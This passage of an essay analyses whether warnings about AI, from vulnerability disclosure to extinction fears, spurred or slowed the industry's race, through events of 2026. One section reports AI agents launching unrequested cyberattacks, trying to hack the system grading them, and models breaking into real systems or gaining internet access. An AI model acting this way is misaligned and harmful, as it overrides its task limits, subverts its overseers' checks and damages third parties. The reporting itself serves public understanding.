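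This is probably the clearest measurement of h, the harm a disclosure adds, but it does not show that disclosure was a mistake. Before disclosure, a few attackers had been breaking into chosen targets for most of a year without the victims knowing. Afterwards there were vastly more attempts, but many were against computers whose owners had installed the patch. Bilge and Dumitraş counted attacks, not damage. They also studied only flaws that attackers already knew about, so secrecy had already failed.

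A patch can reveal a flaw that attackers have not found, since anyone can compare the old code with the new. Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Telang used decoy computers to record attacks and found in 2006 that patching a previously unknown flaw caused a spike in attacks, while patching an already public flaw reduced them. The spike harms people who have not installed the patch. In March 2017 Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in Windows, and two months later the WannaCry worm used the flaw to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals that had not installed the update.

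### Claude Mythos Preview

AI has strained this system by making flaws much easier to find. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. The model could also write programs that exploited the flaws, often without human help.

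Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It described a few flaws that already had patches, but for others it published only cryptographic fingerprints. These are strings of characters that reveal nothing about a flaw, but that the company can later use to prove it knew of the flaw on that date. More than 99 percent of the flaws had no patch yet.

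This was coordinated disclosure applied to a tool instead of a single bug, and the announcement was also a public warning. Within days, the US Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve had called in the heads of large banks to discuss the warning. Mozilla soon released a version of its Firefox browser with fixes for 271 flaws the model had found, which is good evidence that early access helped defenders.

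The restriction itself was less secure. Two weeks after the announcement, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to the model through a contractor's systems. The security company AISLE found that small, freely available models could spot some of the same flaws when shown the right piece of code. This suggests that defenders' head start would be short, but not that attackers already had an equivalent, because searching millions of lines for that piece is a large part of the work. OpenAI offered vetted defenders a security model a week after Anthropic did.

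A head start helps defenders only if they can use it to fix flaws. People still have to confirm each flaw, write a fix that breaks nothing else, and persuade users to install it. The volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software were short of time even before they began receiving reports from an AI model.

### Dangers without a patch

In 2020, AI researchers were borrowing practices from software security to decide what to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that year that the comparison could mislead, because few other dangers can be fixed as quickly and completely as a software flaw. Without such a fix, publication helps defenders less but still helps attackers just as much.

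Even some computers, such as hospital scanners and factory controllers, are hard to repair because their owners cannot easily switch them off. Defending against a new flu strain is harder, because a vaccine takes months to make and longer to distribute. Adamala and colleagues doubt that any countermeasure against mirror bacteria could work across whole ecosystems. Their warning could help only by persuading people not to build the bacteria, which required explaining the danger but not how to overcome the remaining technical obstacles.

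Shevlane and Dafoe expected many harmful uses of AI to be closer to the biological cases than to a software bug. A program that imitates a relative's voice exploits people's trust in voices they know, which no vendor can patch. If a researcher publishes such a method to alert the public, a fraudster can use it the same day, but people and banks may take years to change their habits.

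## AI warnings and the race to build AI

People who warn about AI have published very little that an attacker could use, but critics accuse them of making powerful AI sound so important that others hurried to build it. The philosopher Émile Torres made the charge most fully in a June 2024 Salon article, *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. Torres argued that without the "doomers" there would probably be no race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most mental work at least as well as a capable person.

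### DeepMind's first investor

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, is the best-known advocate of the view that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone. He started as an enthusiast, and in 2001 he created a mailing list whose topics included ways to speed up the "Singularity", the point at which AI begins redesigning itself. In 2006 he, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference.

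Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the summit in 2010, while looking for money to start DeepMind. According to a blogger's *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said that Hassabis got Thiel's attention by talking about chess, then made his real pitch at Thiel's house the next day. Thiel invested about $2 million, although Salon gives $1.85 million and Business Insider $2.25 million. According to Mallaby, nobody else would have backed a company whose first product was clearly more than a decade away.

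A year later Legg wrote on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky had created, that AGI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Yudkowsky's writing had also persuaded Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, that AI was dangerous. Tallinn too invested in DeepMind, though people sometimes exaggerate his role. Replying to the online post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he explained that his fund had missed the first round and ended up with about 1 percent of the company.

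People worried about superintelligence therefore helped DeepMind start when it did. But Yudkowsky helped by introducing Hassabis to Thiel, and the summit attracted people excited about AI as well as people afraid of it. Hassabis had wanted to build AI since his teens, and he could just as well have met Thiel at a conference with no pessimists.

### Musk, Altman and the fear of Google

Thiel had also invested in Elon Musk's rocket company, and through him Musk met Hassabis. In Mallaby's account, Musk said that settling Mars would protect humanity if anything went wrong on Earth. Hassabis answered that his AI could build its own rocket and follow people there. After a long silence, Musk said he thought he wanted to do AI too. He tried to buy DeepMind, but Google bought it in early 2014 for about $650 million.

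That summer, Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a machine much cleverer than people might take control of the future, and that whoever built one first might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Musk recommended the book on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, praised the book in a February 2015 blog post in which he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

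On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and promised to support all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. The court released the correspondence after Musk sued Altman, and a reader compiled it as *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

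Sam Altman's 2015 email to Elon Musk is the best single document supporting the charge that warnings about AI helped start the race to build it. Altman wrote it privately, before he had an AI company to defend, and he treated the danger of AI as a reason to build it. Einstein and Szilard had reasoned similarly about the atomic bomb in 1939, but the rival they feared was Germany, a likely enemy in a coming war, rather than a company like Google.

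OpenAI opened in December 2015 and was competing for staff from the start. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. When Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make counteroffers to the whole team, he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if the company won, because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy.

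The founders also heard that their own plan might be dangerous. In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name the court removed, told Musk that giving AI research away could increase the risk. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, agreed that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but he thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

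Musk told a jury in April 2026 that OpenAI exists because Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for putting humans ahead of digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He was accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission, so it suited him to describe its founding as an act of conscience. Mallaby thinks Musk mainly wanted to dominate the industry. In a 2017 email, Musk's colleagues Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and that his proposed structure would let him become the dictator (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*).

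### Anthropic, and a joke about the Nobel Prize

In 2021 Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Tallinn led its first big funding round, worth $124 million. Anthropic argued in its 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety* that researchers need to work on the most advanced models to learn how to make them safe. It also said there that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and held it back until other companies' public models were nearly as good. If so, it passed up the chance to start the chatbot race that OpenAI began in November 2022. Anthropic has since become one of the strongest competitors in that race.

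Musk moved quickly from warning about AI to building it. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months, and four months later he announced a new AI company, xAI.

Altman has supported the charge. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got him and many others interested in it, helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Altman was teasing a man who wanted OpenAI shut down, and it is hard to believe that someone who built none of the technology did more than anyone else to speed it up. But Altman knew firsthand why he had started OpenAI, and other accounts support his claim about DeepMind.

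### What would have happened anyway

The warnings contributed little to the technology. In deep learning, programmers train a large neural network, made of simple connected units, on examples instead of writing rules. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained such a network on two cheap graphics chips designed for video games. Their program, AlexNet, won an image recognition contest by a wide margin. Hinton had worked on neural networks since the 1970s and became a prominent voice on the risk of extinction only in 2023.

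Companies reacted to AlexNet within months. Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu bid for the three researchers' tiny firm, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. Google had started a deep learning team in 2011. Facebook opened a laboratory in 2013 under Yann LeCun, who dismisses fears of extinction. By late 2012, according to another *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, Thiel had stopped funding DeepMind because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. Hassabis had needed an unusual investor in 2010, but three years later he could make Google, Facebook and Musk compete for DeepMind.

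Commercial rivalry also motivated the funding behind OpenAI's later progress. In a December 2018 email quoted by PC Gamer, Musk, who had already left OpenAI, put its chance of being relevant without dramatic changes at "0%". Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company the following year. Shortly before the deal, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to his superiors that he was very worried because Microsoft was years behind Google in large-scale machine learning. Google researchers also invented the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, and published it in 2017.

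The warnings may still have sped up AI development somewhat. Google had built a chatbot but had not released it when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Mallaby says DeepMind had not been especially worried about OpenAI until then. Soon afterwards, Hassabis told him, "this is war", and Google merged its two AI laboratories. Without OpenAI, Google might have waited another year or more to release a chatbot, although some other start-up could have used the published methods to build one. It is reasonable to guess that the whole field moved ahead by one or two years, but nobody can measure this.

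The warnings had a much clearer effect on which companies lead AI development. Musk testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Without the fear of superintelligence, OpenAI might not exist, and Anthropic would not exist without OpenAI. Google, Facebook and perhaps Microsoft would probably have led instead.

It is harder to say whether the warnings made the builders more careful. Hassabis made Google agree to an oversight committee when he sold DeepMind, and gave Musk a seat on it, but Musk founded a rival in 2015 and the committee no longer exists. OpenAI and Anthropic employ many people to study how to control AI, and a company whose leaders saw no danger would have had less reason to hire them. Yet Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) describes both companies' founding principles as giving way to a race for market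 share. In June 2026 Hassabis, then still running Google DeepMind, told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that he feared a "race to the bottom". The founders' fears may have made each company more careful than an ordinary one, but they may also have led to more companies competing, which made all of them less careful.

### How a race wears down safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used game theory to show how teams that all want to avoid a disaster can still make one likely. Their model works like this:

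- Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum, μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
- That AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

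Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, both know this, and e is 1. The weaker team can score 1.2 by taking no precautions. The stronger team can therefore raise its safety level only to 0.3 without letting its rival overtake it, because 1.5 − 0.3 is also 1.2. The stronger team wins, and its AI causes a disaster 70 percent of the time. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

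The surprising result concerns what the teams know. With two teams, an e of 1 and a μ of 2, averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives these risks:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows nothing about anyone's capabilities has little to gain from skipping precautions, since doing so might not change who wins. A team that learns it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that learns its rival is close behind has to skip precautions to stay in front. Armstrong and colleagues therefore call knowledge of everyone's capabilities an information hazard, because more of it can increase the risk. But if μ were 1, so that skipping precautions helped more relative to skill, the risk would be 50 percent even without that knowledge.

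That conclusion depends on the assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager model a race in which a small lead only somewhat improves a team's chance of winning. Teams in their model compete less when they discover they are far apart and race harder when they discover they are close. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are highly decisive, and otherwise it makes everyone safer.

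AI companies currently seem closer to the second case. They overtake one another every few months and customers can switch easily, so openness about progress probably reduces the risk. That could change if one company's AI became good enough at research to turn a lead of a few weeks into a permanent one.

Real people show some of the same behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more often when they had fallen behind, and they also responded to their opponent's latest move. Their general willingness to take risks did not fully explain their choices. A laboratory game is very different from a company's boardroom, but the experiment suggests that frightening AI developers is not enough to make them develop safely if they are also losing the race.

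### Why a warning can raise the prize

A typical AI warning contains two claims: that AI might escape human control, and that it will be immensely powerful. In the race model, the first claim gives a team that had underestimated the danger a reason to choose a higher s. The second can raise e, because a team that believes the winner will rule the world has good reason to see a rival's victory as almost as bad as a disaster. Musk's emailed remark about "one mind to rule the world" is an example of a high e. In the example above, if e were 0.5 instead of 1, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster would be 40 percent instead of 70.

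A large prize does not raise enmity between rivals (e) if everyone would share it. Few laboratories would rather have no cure for cancer than see a rival find one. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies this idea to a pledge by AI companies to give away part of any enormous future profits. If the winner gave half its winnings to causes that its rivals valued as highly as their own success, enmity would in effect halve. So a warning that describes AI as a danger to everyone and a benefit everyone could share should do less to start a race than one that describes it as a weapon.

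The best-known recent warning is *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired that spring. He argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, that superintelligence would follow soon after, and that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He warned that people might lose control of it and that the laboratories' security was so poor that China could steal their work. He also argued that "the free world must prevail" and predicted that the American government would end up running the project to build superintelligence. He then started an investment fund that bets on AI.

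Five months later the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the recommendation as a sign of a growing belief in Washington that a race with China is under way. President Trump has since written, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In November 2025 he launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. The mission is a federal programme to use AI in scientific research, and is much narrower than the commission's proposal.

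Aschenbrenner's essays may have influenced the commission, but the only evidence here is the timing, and a body set up to study competition with China would probably have recommended competing without him. A more serious problem is that the race may be partly imaginary. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. American fear of a German bomb also outlasted any real German effort to build one. But Germany never learned of the American programme, whereas Chinese officials can read the commission's report and may decide that they need to start racing. The warning would then be a self-fulfilling prophecy, as in Merton's example of two nations preparing for war.

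### Is the alarm a sales pitch?

Serazio (2026), a media scholar at Boston College, accepts in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the risks may be real, but argues that a warning can be both alarm and advertising. A cruder version of this argument claims that AI executives don't believe their own warnings, while Serazio's holds whether or not they do. Companies seeking the highest valuations in history need to be selling the most powerful technology ever built, and warning that it could end civilisation makes it sound that powerful. The warning also suggests that the technology could easily handle everyday work such as answering emails.

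The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* argues that each claim in a warning like Amodei's also appeals to investors. If AI is the most important technology ever, it is worth buying into. If Anthropic is the responsible company, it has an advantage over its rivals, and if China is catching up, investing is patriotic. Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI in January 2026, and seventeen days later Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), adds that such warnings also flatter the people who make them, by presenting them as geniuses whose inventions nobody else can understand.

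The seventeen days prove little, since deals of that size take longer to negotiate. Anthropic was also reporting sales at a rate of $14 billion a year, which investors could value without considering extinction. And many of the people giving the warnings have nothing to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic to write the posts that set off the calls to slow down in September 2026. Yudkowsky wants the whole industry to stop. These cases answer the charge of insincerity but not Serazio's argument, because a sincere warning from someone who has given up a well-paid job may be the most convincing kind of advertisement.

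But it is unclear whether fear of AI attracts customers. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment, so the companies' marketing departments don't seem to think it does. He also concedes that AI is deeply unpopular. The OpenAI emails suggest that recruitment is a better explanation for the warnings. Musk wrote that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent. OpenAI was then offering salaries of $175,000, plus a bonus, to people who could earn $800,000 a year at Facebook. The belief that they were protecting humanity from Google helped persuade recruits to accept less money.

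A related accusation is that companies talk about doom to win rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Their political activity mostly contradicts this. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's main AI safety bill in 2024. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, has given millions of dollars to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against strict state laws on AI. Anthropic, however, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports such laws. A company can profit from sounding dangerous and still fight the rules that the danger would justify, so its lobbying spending is better evidence of its intentions than its founders' writing about extinction.

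## AI warnings and attempts to slow AI

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who had all warned about AI before they started building it, said the industry should slow down. Others had been asking for a slowdown since 2023, with little success. The companies have since taken some steps of their own, but no American law or international agreement limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

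### From the pause letter to California's law

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk. No major laboratory paused in response.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still considers that letter premature. He argues that nobody could have used the extra time well, because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This is a reasonable point about laboratory research, but governments could have used the time to write laws, which took California until 2025.

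Two months after the letter, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Hinton signed it. The statement included no specific action, so signing it didn't commit a company to do anything. But the statement made the fear of extinction much harder to dismiss as eccentric.

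That November the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm, but they did not agree to any limits on AI. The more useful result was that Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test advanced models, and several companies promised to cooperate with them.

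The clearest link between a warning and a proposed law is in California. In 2024 the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored a state bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it singled out large models regardless of whether they were used for risky purposes. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and protects employees who raise concerns, but does not limit what developers may build.

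In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, a large group of AI agents at OpenAI carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. People call this the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident; Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data. By Amodei's account, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack into the system grading their work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was very small. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, published an investigation on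 26 August.

Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, so he had a reason to stress the incident. But he also wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the danger AI poses to humanity. Within days, several of the industry's leaders said development should slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

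### Amodei's three steps

In his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the start of the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

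He did not propose to stop training models. His plan had three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives a team of outsiders the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents. Some banks already have government supervisors working inside them. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
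2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Competition law may forbid some of these agreements, so governments would have to help.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China. Amodei thought a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to reach. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still.

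The second step matters most for the race between companies. As in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a company that slows down alone soon loses its lead. If every company slows by the same amount, the leader keeps its lead and can take more precautions. The first step makes a deal to slow down together more credible, because each company would otherwise have to trust its rivals' word.

### Who agreed

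OpenAI had moved in the same direction a few days earlier. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes a post by OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, supporting mandatory national safety requirements and international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop. After Amodei's essay, Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He expected progress to remain rapid, but thought it should be slower than it could be. He also said the company did not need to wait for a new law or an exemption from competition rules to act.

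Musk publicly agreed with Amodei, and Hassabis also supported slowing down. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown. His refusal mattered because if one well-funded company carries on, all the others have a reason to do the same.

President Trump replied on 13 September. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no details. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He also thought winning would help deal with the risks. President Reagan had likewise treated the danger of nuclear winter as an argument for his missile defence plan.

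By late September, the Trump administration and its allies were "lonely" in insisting that AI should speed up without government ground rules, according to *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026). Even Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, sounded more cautious than Trump.

### The channel to Beijing

Xi visited Washington that month. Before the two presidents met, American and Chinese officials had already held a dialogue on AI as part of their trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The presidents agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, ABC News reported on 26 September (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They signed no formal AI agreement. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials had announced plans for the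 channel before the summit began.

The White House said a separate "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry said it was willing to keep talking but wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI rules (Xinhua, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*).

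On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The incident channel would let each government alert the other to a serious accident. A week later neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

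The dialogue was still due to meet on 17 November, but it is unclear whether it did. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on the 19th, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism in its account of the meeting, and that Trump said on the same trip that he opposed global regulation of AI.

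These talks have precedents. American and Chinese officials discussed AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The incident channel is new. It could prevent one country from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack, but it does not slow AI development in either country.

Both governments are still competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. Bessent said staying ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The name of the dialogue also reflects this ambition. Bostrom had used the word "superintelligence" in a warning, but the Trump administration now prefers it as a general term for AI. The White House said Xi had agreed to use the term too, according to CBS News' *Trump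 and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

### A voluntary accord

On 29 September Trump hosted the heads of the big AI companies at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed an accord with him on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Meta signed, although Zuckerberg had opposed a coordinated slowdown two weeks earlier. The accord dealt with supervision and did not require companies to slow down, so he could sign it without changing his position.

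The accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). If it did, the accord could matter a great deal, because audits are worth much more when companies cannot refuse or cancel them.

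### What the companies did

OpenAI says it has paused some of its work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. It then paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI says its most advanced training now runs without a live internet connection. It also said in September that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

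These pauses were short, and OpenAI resumed training after each one. They were more like stops to fix a fault than the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter. Still, an eleven-day pause puts a company at a disadvantage when its rivals keep working, and it shows that a leading developer can stop when it wants to.

Anthropic announced its main steps on 30 November, in a second essay by Amodei. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists what the company says it has done:

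- It has delayed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data.
- It has paused the general release of new frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, until it gets better at detecting misuse.
- It has moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others.
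- After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on future models.
- It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Anthropic says no incident caused the six-week delay and that it will wait longer if its safety work is not ready by January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The next model's release date will be the main evidence of whether the delay slowed Anthropic, because a company that starts six weeks late can make up the time with more computers or better methods. Large technical projects also often start late for ordinary reasons.

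#### Faster, according to METR

On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers believed that much of the increase came from AI itself. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, describe how METR reached this estimate. Anthropic invited METR's researchers to examine internal data for about 11 weeks from mid-August and to interview employees. METR relies on donations and does not accept payment from the companies it assesses, although they give it free use of their models.

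The estimate is uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The concern may be sincere, because the best proof that AI is speeding up research might also teach rivals how to do it. But the removal means that outsiders must take the most important part of this warning on trust.

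The finding does not show that Amodei was insincere. He had said that AI was speeding up, and this was his main reason for wanting to slow it down. METR also finished collecting its data before the delay to the next model. But the company kept accelerating for at least six weeks after his essay.

The delay is also small compared with the acceleration. Suppose Anthropic worked at twice last year's pace for 46 weeks and made no progress in the other six. It would still make 77 percent more progress than it did the year before. The actual delay would probably matter less than this, since staff can improve existing models while they wait for the next one.

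In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges part of this problem. Anthropic's strategy is to lead the industry so that others copy its precautions, and he concedes that leading also accelerates the field. He still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian countries might then build advanced AI first.

His rivals have given him little reason to expect them to wait. The day before his second essay, Google DeepMind credited the latest advance in its Gemini models to AI's help in improving itself. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. If two companies that both say they want outside scrutiny could not agree on that, agreeing on how fast to develop AI will be much harder.

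Anthropic says that embedded evaluators have started work at the company, which partly fulfills one promise. METR's study shows why such evaluators are useful. Without the study, the public would have had only the company's own account of how fast it was moving.

### Bills in Congress

The leaders of both parties in the House of Representatives responded to the September warnings, but neither offered a concrete plan. The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, wanted "some guardrails" without losing ground to China, and added that "we don't need everybody to panic right now". Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, said Congress should act so that the country could slow AI development. Even narrow attempts to regulate the technology industry had repeatedly failed in Congress.

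Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both on the left of American politics, have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, which is close to the request in the October 2025 statement. Amodei instead wants a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and broader measures to pace development. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using one internally.

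A ban would be simpler to explain but hard to draft, because lawmakers would have to define superintelligence before anyone had built it. Amodei's version would be easier to adapt as models change, but it relies on evaluators who can recognise dangerous progress and regulators willing to act on the evaluators' findings. It would also let Anthropic keep selling its products, which is a reason to examine the details closely but not to reject the idea.

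Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, and the new members take office in January. A bill to regulate AI will therefore have a better chance of reaching a vote in 2027. Trump could still veto it, and an override needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A modest law that gave the September accord legal force looks more likely than a ban or a speed limit.

### Warnings, incidents or elections

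Amodei said he changed his position because he was seeing faster progress and because of the Hugging Face incident. He did not say that any warning had persuaded him. He had worked on AI's risks since at least 2016, so he hardly needed persuading that they existed. OpenAI likewise said that its September pause followed a failure of containment, not an argument. At both companies, something that had already gone wrong seems to have mattered more than new predictions.

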